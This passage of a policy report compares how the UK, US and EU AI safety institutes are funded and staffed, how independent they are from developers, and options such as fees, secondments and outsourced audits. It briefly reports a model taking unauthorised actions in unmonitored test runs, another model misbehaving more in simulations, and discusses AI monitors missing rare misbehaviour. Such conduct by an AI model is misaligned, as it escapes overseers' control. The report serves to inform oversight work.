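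CAISI's access to American models seemed to be growing on 5 May 2026, when the Commerce Department announced that Google, Microsoft and xAI would hand over new models for security testing before release. CNA's *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* reported that the announcement disappeared from the department's website within a week. The White House had told CAISI to take it down while officials finished an executive order on AI, according to unnamed sources in Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a republished Wall Street Journal article. The removal does not show that the companies withdrew from the agreements.

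The same article reports that in June, Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and other officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while the administration put the order into effect. Some officials saw this as an attempt by Cairncross and his allies to gain more control over testing. A White House spokeswoman replied that the whole administration was working closely together. CAISI continued to test models for the government but had still not resumed publishing its assessments in November, according to AP.

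Head Topics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void* links the halt to August instead. This is probably a misreading of when Congress began asking about the halt, because the Wall Street Journal had already reported it in June.

At least one assessment with CAISI's name on it appeared after the halt. In late July, AISI posted a joint study with CAISI of the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model. The study found that Kimi K3 trailed the leading American closed-weight models. The administration may have made an exception for joint work, or for a result favorable to American companies, but it has given no public explanation.

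CAISI's silence since June is therefore poor evidence of what it can do with $10 million a year. It may be doing excellent work that only officials see. But outsiders can no longer check its methods or build on its results.

#### The export controls on Mythos and Fable

Inside the government, too, CAISI's tests seem to have had little influence. The Commerce Department formally imposed the export controls, but according to Transformer, the real decision came out of a struggle among people the president listened to, including his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, the investor David Sacks and several business leaders. Chris Fall, then CAISI's head, was briefed on the technology and held technical meetings with Anthropic, but it was Bessent and Wiles who pressed the department to work with the company on restoring access.

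CAISI had a similarly small part in the decision to delay OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and then approve it. A larger testing budget would have given CAISI more results to present at these meetings, but nobody there had to take them into account.

### The AI Office's first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within four weeks of getting its new powers. Mondaq (2026) dates the requests to 29 August 2026, though some accounts give 24 August.

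One set of requests covered safety and security, including outside evaluations and how companies monitor models already on the market. The Commission has not named the recipients, but Commissioner Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the world's most advanced models. The other set was for detailed summaries of training data and explanations of how companies comply with copyright law. It went to more than 30 companies that had not published such a summary and had not joined informal talks with the Office.

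A developer that ignores such a request, or gives a misleading answer, risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue. For Anthropic, 3 percent of its revenue from January to September 2026 alone would be about $1 billion. This gives the Office considerable power over even very large companies. The developer's staff also do most of the work, since they have to write the answers. But the Office needs experts who can tell a good answer from an evasive one, and its safety unit has only 38 people.

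The Office can run its own evaluation if the information it receives is insufficient. Mondaq lists evaluations among the steps developers should expect, which suggests that the Office had not run one by the time of publication. This is not yet a sign of failure, since it would make sense for the Office to wait for the answers first. The Office has not yet shown that it can test a frontier model, although it has shown that it can demand information.

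### Output and resources compared

| | AISI | CAISI | AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money a year | £66m | $10m, or about $15m with the loan | no separate budget |
| Power to compel developers | none | none | yes, since August 2026 |
| Own published tests of frontier models | many | some, but halted in June 2026 | none known |
| Clearest result | weaknesses that developers acknowledge in their own reports | joint tests with AISI before release | binding requests to more than 30 companies |

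AISI has published the most, possibly because it has the most money for testing, but it also has better access to models than the AI Office, stronger political support than CAISI and fewer legal duties than a regulator. With only three institutes to compare and at least four possible causes, nobody can work out how much each cause contributed.

Changes within a single institute are more informative. CAISI received about $10 million a year from 2024 to 2026. It published tests of leading American models in 2024 but stopped publishing its own assessments in 2026. The AI Office had almost the same number of staff in late July 2026 as in August, but it could not send binding requests until August. In both cases output changed a lot while resources barely changed, so politics and legal powers can make a large difference on their own. This does not show that money is unimportant.

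AISI's additional £120 million may be a better test of how funding affects an institute's work. If AISI publishes longer tasks with more human comparisons while its access and political support stay the same, the new money will be the most likely reason.

Under-resourced institutes can evaluate frontier models. AISI has done it on a budget that Anthropic earns in less than half a day, and CAISI's predecessor helped to test leading models on about $10 million a year. Institutes with budgets like these can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but they seem to have trouble measuring how far that ability goes and keeping their tests hard enough for the next model.

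### What developers supplied

AISI's results also depended on help that its budget could not have bought. Anthropic gave it Mythos Preview, which was not on sale to the public, and later a newer version. Because developers regard AISI as a trusted partner, they also let it switch off the filters that block dangerous requests, which an ordinary customer cannot do at any price. AISI has also tested the monitors that frontier developers use internally.

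This cooperation is voluntary, and a developer could end it without breaking any British law. The New York Times reported that AISI does not receive information about how developers train their leading models. AISI has agreed on partnerships with individual companies, including a research agreement with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and one with Microsoft in May 2026 that covers tests of dangerous capabilities and safeguards.

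Access before August 2026 also had little to do with legal power. In April, AISI got Mythos Preview for safety testing without any such power, while the AI Office, then a few months away from its new powers, did not. Anthropic presumably expected a useful result from AISI's experienced testers and may also have wanted a good relationship with the British government.

The institutes also benefit from hiring developers' former employees. Recruits such as Irving, Leung and Christiano know how developers train and test models, which makes up for some of the information the companies withhold. Confidentiality agreements may limit how much of that knowledge they can use.

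#### The Alignment Project

Companies also pay for research that AISI organises. The Alignment Project, which AISI launched in July 2025, funds outside researchers who work on alignment. It started with more than £15 million, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Anthropic and Amazon Web Services were among the first backers, alongside the Canadian AI Safety Institute, British research agencies and several charities. OpenAI and Microsoft joined later. By February 2026 the fund had £27 million and had chosen its first 60 projects, enough for an average of at most £450,000 each.

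Researchers can apply for grants of up to £1 million. Amazon offered up to £5 million in cloud computing credits, and private investors can put money into alignment start-ups. The launch announcement does not break down the other contributions, so the companies' share of the £27 million is unclear. None of the announced support goes to the salaries of AISI's own testers.

#### Credits for the AI Biosecurity Lab

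The largest company contribution is up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic for a different British body, the new AI Biosecurity Lab. The full amount is three times AISI's annual budget, but this comparison overstates the companies' generosity because credits are valued at the price customers pay. If serving a model costs a developer about 15 percent of that price, as Tom's Hardware's estimate for Anthropic implies, the full £200 million would cost the two companies about £30 million. The lab may also use fewer credits.

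The credits are still useful to a lab that needs to use models heavily, and the companies can provide them more cheaply than anyone else. But the lab cannot use them to pay a virologist or to rent a competitor's model. If the lab uses the models only as research tools, the credits resemble a large discount. The conflict of interest is more serious if the lab also tells ministers how dangerous those models are, because it will then be judging two companies that provide its most valuable supplies.

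### How company help could bias the institutes

An institute's managers can feel pressure to please a developer even without a bribe or threat, because they know that another model is coming and that the developer can refuse them access to it.

This could influence which tests an institute chooses, because it will build the ones its access permits. AISI gets models but no information about their training, so it can more easily examine what a model does than whether the company took risks in training it. If a developer offers good access for cyber tests and poor access for tests of its training data, the institute's programme may gradually match what the developer is comfortable with, even though each decision along the way would look sensible.

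The developer also decides when the institute receives a model, and if the model arrives late, the institute has time only for quick tests. An institute that finds a problem a day before release can ask for a delay, but AISI cannot require one.

Publication is harder to judge from outside. An institute might soften its wording, wait until after a launch to publish, or give the details only to the company. AISI keeps much of its research private and shares it only with certain government agencies and companies. It has good security reasons for this, since a detailed account of a weakness could help criminals. But outsiders see only some of AISI's findings and cannot check how it chose them.

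Bias could also make a model look more dangerous than it is. An institute that wants a larger budget benefits from alarming results, and a developer may not mind them much. When AISI announced that Mythos Preview was the first model to take over its simulated network, it also gave Anthropic official confirmation that its model was ahead of its competitors' models.

#### Safeguards

The most important safeguard is taxpayer funding for AISI's own testing. If a company left the Alignment Project, it would hurt outside researchers, but AISI could still pay its staff. Hogarth also removed one personal conflict of interest by selling his Anthropic shares. After its July incident, AISI said it intended to have METR, an independent research group that evaluates AI models, review what happened.

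AISI publishes much of its testing software, so other researchers can examine its methods. It can also test open-weight models without their developers' consent. In July it used such tests to find that the best open-weight models were only four to seven months behind closed-weight models on cyber tasks, though it still needed closed models for the comparison.

AISI has some bargaining power too, because it works with several developers. A company that cut it off while competitors kept cooperating would appear to have something to hide. AISI would have much less bargaining power if several companies became less cooperative at the same time.

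The Alignment Project's advisory board is a less convincing safeguard. It includes respected academics such as Yoshua Bengio and Shafi Goldwasser, but also Sydney Levine, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Zico Kolter, who joined OpenAI's board in 2024. Experts with industry connections can improve a research programme, and their presence does not show that they favoured anyone. But the government's announcement identifies Kolter only by his university post, and it should have mentioned his seat on OpenAI's board.

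#### Whether anyone has shown bias

Neither the New York Times nor Transformer describes a case of a company's help changing AISI's findings, although finding one was not the aim of either article. AISI has also published results that its partners probably did not want. Anthropic and OpenAI both back the Alignment Project, but AISI named Anthropic's Mythos 5 as the source of nearly all the unauthorised actions in July and reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra misbehaved more often than earlier models in AISI's simulations.

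These examples make crude favouritism unlikely, but they can't rule out subtler bias, because nobody outside AISI knows which tests it dropped or which findings it kept private. AISI could provide better evidence by recording its planned tests before it receives each model and releasing the record a year or so later. Readers could then see whether unwelcome results were more likely than others to go unpublished or come out late.

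In the United States, the government has interfered with CAISI's work more visibly than any developer has. Officials stopped CAISI's publications, and critics of its informal reporting line to the White House fear that officials could also alter or suppress findings to suit the technology industry, according to Head Topics.

Some of that industry supported CAISI, however. OpenAI discussed the importance of preserving CAISI's power with administration officials and publicly called for the centre to have more resources and responsibilities. OpenAI may sincerely value CAISI's expertise, but it also had a commercial reason to prefer a civilian centre that tests models by agreement, since security agencies might judge a new model too risky and slow its release.

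## Ways to pay for independent evaluation

A government that wants more or better evaluation can pay its testers more, borrow experts for a year or two, charge developers a fee, buy tests from outside bodies, or share and automate the work. It will probably have to combine some of these. A fee, for example, would bring in money, but an institute couldn't spend it on higher salaries unless the pay rules changed.

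### Higher pay by exemption

The most direct option is to exempt an institute's technical staff from ordinary pay rules. The cost depends on which offer the government tries to match. If developers paid £600,000, AISI would have to add £455,000 to its standard maximum of £145,000. For 100 staff, that would cost £45.5 million a year, or 69 percent of a £66 million budget.

The £600,000 is only an assumption. The best public evidence on developers' pay is still the rough range of $500,000 to $1 million based on OpenAI's leaked accounts. The table applies it to the research engineer in the earlier comparison, who costs AISI $147,000 including the pension contribution:

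| What AISI matches | Extra cost per person | Extra cost for 100 staff | Share of £66m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary in the ordinary offer ($300,000) | $153,000 | £11m | 17% |
| Whole ordinary offer ($500,000) | $353,000 | £26m | 40% |
| Whole strong offer ($1 million) | $853,000 | £63m | 96% |

Matching the salary alone looks like the best value, because it closes the part of the pay gap that doesn't depend on a share price. Matching the whole ordinary offer would use about two thirds of AISI's new money, if the £120 million promised in October covers three years. CAISI could not afford to match the whole offer, because doing so for 30 technical staff would cost about $9.6 million a year, nearly its entire appropriation.

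The U.S. Code's *Hiring critical technical experts* lets the Commerce Department pay some NIST scientists and engineers more than the ordinary federal pay ceiling of $197,200, up to a limit tied to the vice president's salary (about $290,000). But the law allows only 15 of these positions across all of NIST, and the authority expires in August 2027. If CAISI got all 15 and paid each person $290,000 instead of $150,000, it would spend $2.1 million more a year.

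The U.S. House of Representatives' *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026), a bill from Representative Ted Lieu, would extend the authority by two years without adding places. It would also authorise only $10 million for CAISI in 2027, so CAISI would have to cut something else to pay for any raises. The Energy Department offers a precedent with more places but a lower pay limit. The U.S. Code's *Special hiring authority for scientific, engineering, and project management personnel* lets the department hire up to 60 experts outside the civil-service rules, with basic pay of up to about $228,000. Congress could give CAISI a similar number of places at NIST's higher limit.

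The AI Office could raise some salaries without any exemption by hiring temporary agents instead of contract agents. According to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026), a temporary agent or official cost an average of €237,657 in 2025, including overheads, and a contract agent €126,839. Upgrading all 38 posts in the safety unit would add at most €4.2 million a year. Part of the difference reflects seniority, so an engineer's raise would be smaller than the averages suggest.

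The main objection to higher pay is that it could start a bidding war the government is bound to lose. A developer that wants an AISI engineer can outbid a £370,000 salary, and ministers would have to explain why a tester earns more than twice as much as the prime minister. But AISI has already hired about a hundred technical staff at far lower salaries, so it doesn't need to outbid developers for every hire. It could pay the ordinary developer rate to 15 specialists it can't otherwise get, for about £4 million a year. The other 85 would still resent this, but it seems more defensible than leaving an institute without a virologist.

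### Short appointments and secondments

A government can ask people to accept lower pay for a year or two instead of matching a developer's pay for a whole career. This is the idea behind Kratsios's "tours of duty". Recruits who expect to return to industry give up high pay only for that time, and may go back with useful experience.

The United States has several schemes for bringing outside experts into government temporarily. Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, a federal agency can borrow someone from a university, a state government or certain non-profits for up to two years, and extend the loan for two more. The expert can stay on the home employer's payroll while the agency reimburses some or all of the salary, so the expert can earn more than the federal pay scale allows. For decades the National Science Foundation ran many of its grant programmes with borrowed academics.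 Companies can't lend staff under that law, but the Pentagon has a separate exchange in which the company keeps paying its employee. The Trump administration's Tech Force, which began in December 2025, hires technologists directly for about two years.

Borrowing ten academics would cost CAISI $3 million a year if it repaid their employers $300,000 for each. Short stays cost more per productive year because newcomers spend their first months learning. If someone costs $200,000 a year and needs six months to learn, a productive year costs $400,000 on a one-year stay and about $267,000 on a two-year stay. For someone from a frontier developer who needs only a month, it costs about $218,000 on a one-year stay.

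That person also brings the worst conflict of interest. An engineer who plans to return to a developer has a reason not to embarrass it, and one who holds its shares has a more immediate one. American law generally bars federal employees from working on matters that affect their own finances, so a recruit may have to sell shares or stay away from the company's models. The rules on what people do after they leave are weaker. Former officials can never represent a company before the government on a specific case they handled in office, and senior officials face broader limits for a year. These rules would not normally stop a tester from leaving to write code for the developer immediately. In Britain, departments can make senior staff wait up to two years before taking certain jobs.

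Longer waiting periods for everyone would deter the people an institute wants to hire, unless it paid them to wait. If 50 people left AISI's technical team each year and AISI paid each of them six months of a £95,000 salary, it would spend about £2.4 million on salaries, less than 4 percent of its budget. AISI could save most of that by applying the rule only to people who join a company whose models they have tested.

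Recusal is harder, because a former Anthropic engineer who hopes to join OpenAI should test neither company's models, which leaves very little frontier work to do. Secondments from universities or other governments avoid most of this problem. The Commission's team that supervises large online platforms had the equivalent of 12 full-time national experts in 2025, at €132,180 each, only slightly more than a contract agent. National experts can still have divided loyalties, for instance if a French official has to test a model from Mistral, the leading French developer. An institute could reasonably use secondees to build tasks and train staff, and leave the final judgement on a model to permanent employees.

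### Fees on developers

Many regulators get their money from the companies they oversee. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority covers its budget with fees from financial firms rather than taxes. The US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency charges the national banks it supervises, so its budget doesn't depend on whether Congress passes a spending bill in time. CAISI would benefit from the same protection.

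The sums would be trivial for developers. If OpenAI and Anthropic had a combined run rate of $135 billion, a 0.1 percent fee would raise $135 million a year, one and a half times AISI's £66 million and 13.5 times CAISI's appropriation. The companies could dispute a run rate, so a fee based on the previous year's audited revenue would be easier to enforce, but it would lag behind the industry's fast growth. A 0.1 percent fee on OpenAI's 2025 revenue of about $13 billion would raise only about $13 million.

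#### The European platform fee

The closest precedent is the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. Each year the Commission estimates the cost of supervising the largest platforms and search engines in the coming year and divides it among them based on their average monthly users in the EU. The fee can't exceed 0.05 percent of a provider's worldwide net income, and the money goes to supervision instead of the general budget, according to the European Commission (2023). In 2025 the Commission charged €54.8 million for 2026, and every company paid on time.

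Meta and TikTok also challenged their first fees in court, and the EU's General Court annulled the decisions setting them on 10 September 2025. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2025) explains that the Commission had put its method of counting users in the wrong kind of legal act. The court found nothing wrong with the duty to pay, and kept the fees in force for up to a year after its judgments became final while the Commission corrected the procedure. Both cases are now under appeal. By March 2026 there were eleven cases over the fees, including challenges by Google, Amazon and the fashion retailer Zalando. In August, Brandstätter's *EU platform user-counting rules create legal uncertainty beyond Big Tech* (2026) reported that the method was still causing legal uncertainty.

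Meta expected to pay €11 million in DSA fees for 2024, according to Brussels Signal's *Meta and TikTok defeat European Commission in court on DSA fees* (2025). A company of Meta's size presumably cares more about the precedent and the formula than the money. An AI fee would need a definition of revenue, users or computing that could withstand a similar court challenge, and lawmakers should write that definition into the law itself.

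The profit cap would be a mistake for AI. The fee depends partly on whether a company made a profit or a loss in the previous year (Insurance Journal, 2025). OpenAI lost about $21 billion in 2025, so it could pay nothing even though its models are among those that most need testing.

The platform fee also shows that secure money doesn't guarantee staff. In 2025 the Commission spent €15.7 million less than the €58.2 million it had planned. It recruited 80 people for platform work that year, but later than expected. The unspent money will count towards the costs for 2027.

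A report by the think tank Pour Demain proposed at least 160 AI supervisors by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* The platform team cost about €153,000 per full-time post in 2025, so 160 people with the same mix of contracts would cost €24.5 million a year. The platform team spent about as much on contractors, computer systems and other running costs as it did on staff. If AI supervision needed the same, the total would be around €49 million a year, slightly less than the platform fee already raises. But the AI Act contains no such fee, and the Commission did not plan one under the Digital Markets Act either, according to PYMNTS's *European Commission Has No Plans for Digital Markets Act Supervisory Fee*.

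A European fee would also fall mostly on American companies. Soares reported that when the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google in 2026, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened it with serious consequences. A fee of a few million euros per developer would be much smaller, but Washington might still treat it as a serious matter. Britain would face the same problem and would also need a new law, since AISI has no power to charge fees.

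#### Keeping the payer at a distance

The main objection to fees is that an agency may come to see the companies that pay for it as its customers. American drug companies have paid the Food and Drug Administration for reviews since 1992, and an application with clinical data now costs more than $4 million. Congress renews the fees every five years, after the agency negotiates performance goals with the industry, including review deadlines. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues found in 2008 that drugs the agency approved just before a deadline later had more safety problems than other drugs. The agency disputed this. If the finding is right, the deadlines did more harm than the fees themselves, and an AI institute with 30 days to test a model should be careful about promising fast results in return for a fee.

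Lawmakers could reduce the danger by having Congress or Parliament set the institute's budget and a tax authority collect the money. The tax authority would divide the budget among developers by a formula, and the institute would have no say in who pays what. For a CAISI budget of $100 million, the two companies in the example would pay 0.074 percent of their revenue. The fee should not depend on the number of tests or their results, and a developer should have to pay even if it objects to the institute's findings. A company could still lobby the legislature for a smaller institute, as it can now, but it could not threaten the institute's income by itself.

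#### Industry-funded bodies

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a different arrangement, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, describes FINRA as an industry-funded, self-regulatory organisation supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission. Thomas (2026) had proposed a similar plan in April, and Google adopted the structure in June. Kahn's *A FINRA for AI?* (2026) reports that support grew over the summer, and King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent discussed the model with the industry.

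Developers would at first share models with the new body voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Because the body would be private, it could set its own salaries. FINRA itself isn't bound by federal pay scales and has a budget of more than $1 billion a year. The new body would avoid the two obstacles that have held CAISI back most, its appropriation and the pay ceiling.

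But Hassabis also wants companies to provide most of the computing and technical talent, according to SiliconANGLE. A board of independent experts would oversee the work, but the people who build the tests and interpret the results could be on loan from the companies being tested. This seems worse than a compulsory fee, which would let the body hire its own staff. A government supervisor would also need enough expertise to notice a weak test, and a law alone would not provide it. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, prefers a federal agency with the power to block releases from the day it opens, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). That agency would be more independent, but without a pay exemption it would have CAISI's hiring problem on a larger scale.

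### Buying evaluations from outside bodies

A government can also pay an outside organisation to employ the testers. In July 2025 the EU AI Office invited bids for €9 million of technical help with the systemic risks of general-purpose models, paid from the Digital Europe Programme (Werner, 2025, *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring*). At $824,000 per evaluation, the price in the earlier example, that would buy about 13. But some of the money will go to studies and tools, and it has to last for the whole contract.

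Independent evaluators can do this work well, including METR, which tests frontier models without taking payment from developers for it. But they have to hire in the same market as everyone else. If a contractor's staff cost $400,000 a year each instead of $200,000, the staff cost of the example evaluation doubles to $1.2 million. With the other items and a 20 percent margin for the contractor, the price comes to about $1.7 million, and CAISI's $10 million would buy fewer than six evaluations instead of twelve. When the government outsources, it therefore still pays the higher salaries through the contract price, but it can do so legally without a change to the civil-service rules.

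#### Audits that developers pay for

Some laws put the cost on developers instead. California's SB 53 mostly requires disclosure, including how much large developers use outside evaluators. Illinois's SB 315 also requires independent audits. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* lists both laws and New York's RAISE Act among the state measures a federal system could build on.

Obernolte's *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, July 2026) would require large frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they had followed their own published safety frameworks. Such an audit is different from an evaluation, because a company can follow a weak framework perfectly and still release a dangerous model.

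The largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also face assessments by licensed "independent verification organisations". These organisations would judge whether a developer's protections against catastrophic risk were adequate. Each would have to disclose its funding and prove its independence from the AI industry. It could lose its licence if the models it had verified turned out to be badly protected, unless it had found the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. This rule is sensible because it gives verifiers something to lose by being too lenient.

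A weakness of the yearly audit is that the developer chooses and pays the auditor. The bill forbids either side to have a financial interest in the other, but an auditor that wants next year's contract has one in practice. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks similarly chose and paid the credit-rating agencies that rated their products too generously.

Governments can change this without paying for the audits. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a remedy on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random instead of letting the factories choose them, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund and had some of their readings checked again. Those auditors reported pollution far more honestly, and the factories reduced their emissions. A regulator could copy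 all three measures for AI, though it would have fewer auditors to choose from and much harder things to measure.

#### The expertise that has to stay in government

The usual objection to outsourcing is that a government without its own experts can't tell a good evaluation from a bad one. Officials need to recognize, for example, when a model failed because the contractor gave it poor tools.

In 2025 the Commission's platform team spent €21.2 million on its own staff for fee-funded supervision and €3.5 million on nine contracts for technical support, about six times as much on staff as on outside expertise. An AI institute could probably rely more on contractors than that, but it would still need people to write the specification, question the methods and repeat some of the tests. If it bought ten evaluations a year at $1.7 million each, kept 15 experts at $200,000 each and repeated one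 evaluation itself for $824,000, it would spend just under $21 million, with less than a fifth going to checking the contractors. CAISI could afford this on the $28 million the administration has requested, but not on its present budget.

### Sharing and automating the work

Several institutes can use the same tasks, human results and analysis, which make up most of an evaluation's cost. If three of them split the cost of the $824,000 evaluation equally, each would pay about $275,000, plus coordination costs.

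Shared tests would help small institutes most. Australia's institute will receive A$30 million over four years, according to *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference*, an opinion piece in Pearls and Irritations. The piece calls for more money and complains that Australia had no chance to test Claude Mythos. The funding is about US$5 million a year, enough for six evaluations at full price or 18 at a third of the price. But shared tests wouldn't give Australia access to Mythos, because only Anthropic could grant that.

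Transformer reports that AISI and CAISI already have an agreement to share research and model testing, and their joint study of Kimi K3 shows that the agreement still works, at least for open-weight models. They can also share tools. METR now uses AISI's Inspect software, and a task written for Inspect can run at another institute with little extra work. Human results are worth sharing too, since the time a professional takes on a task doesn't depend on which institute is paying.

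Sharing results from tests of confidential models is more difficult. A developer that gives AISI early access might stop doing so if AISI passed the results to the AI Office, which can fine the developer. Lieu's bill tries to avoid this problem within the United States by barring government agencies from using information that a company shares with NIST under the bill to regulate that company. This would make developers more open with CAISI, but agencies could not use the shared information to act against a developer, even if it showed a danger. A softer arrangement would be to share the tasks and methods freely but ask the developer before sharing its results.

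A flaw in a shared test can also mislead every institute that uses it. If a mock network contains an easy shortcut, three institutes that use it will all overestimate the model, and their agreement will look like confirmation. Institutes can guard against this by sharing most tasks and keeping some of their own. That reduces the savings, but their own tasks are also useful if the shared ones leak.

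#### AI systems as testers

AI systems can write new tasks, run tests and read the records, and reading is the easiest of these to automate. In the example evaluation, each of the 2,000 attempts produces a record of about 400,000 tokens, so a model could read them all once for about $800 at $1 per million tokens. A person who spent half an hour on each record would need 1,000 hours, which would cost over $100,000. If automation saved a third of all staff time, the evaluation would cost $624,000 instead of $824,000, and AISI's £66 million would pay for 143 evaluations a year instead of 108.

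The saving depends on how reliably the AI reader detects bad behaviour. Suppose testers have 10,000 records and the model under test misbehaves in 100 of them. A reader that catches 90 percent of the bad cases and wrongly flags 5 percent of the good ones will flag 90 real cases and 495 false ones. Staff would read 585 records instead of 10,000, though only about 15 percent of those would show real misbehaviour.

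The other ten cases remain among 9,415 records that nobody has looked at. If staff check 300 of these at random, they will find none of the ten about three times in four. They would need to check roughly 3,000 to rule out a rate of one in a thousand, which would remove much of the saving. Missing a few cases matters little if the behaviour is common, but it may matter more than anything else if the behaviour is rare and dangerous.

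The reader model can also miss the same things as the model it examines, especially if the same company trained both. An institute could use readers from different developers and plant known examples of misbehaviour to see how many they catch. A model that writes tasks may produce many that resemble one another or have no solution, so an expert still has to attempt a sample of them. Automated tests also still need monitoring. AISI's July incident began in runs that nobody was monitoring live, and an institute that tripled its runs without improving its monitoring would risk another.

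### The options compared

The costs below use the examples above, so they are rough and cover different amounts of work.

| Option | Yearly cost | Speed | Independence from developers | Legal change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher pay for 100 AISI staff | £11m for salary alone, £26m for the ordinary offer | months, once approved | high | ministerial approval in Britain; a new law for more than a few posts in the United States |
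| Ten borrowed academics at CAISI | about $3m | months | high for academics, low for developers' staff | none |
| Compulsory fee | raises $135m at 0.1% of revenue | a year or more, then possible lawsuits | high if lawmakers set the budget and formula | new law in all three places |
| Ten outside evaluations with in-house checks | about $21m | months for a tender | high if the government chooses the tester | none for contracts; a new law for compulsory audits |
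| Evaluation shared by three institutes | about $275,000 each per evaluation | weeks for tools, longer for confidential models | high, but with shared errors | agreements between institutes and with developers |
| Automated reading and task writing | may save about $200,000 per evaluation | already possible in part | lower if the reader comes from the developer under test | none |
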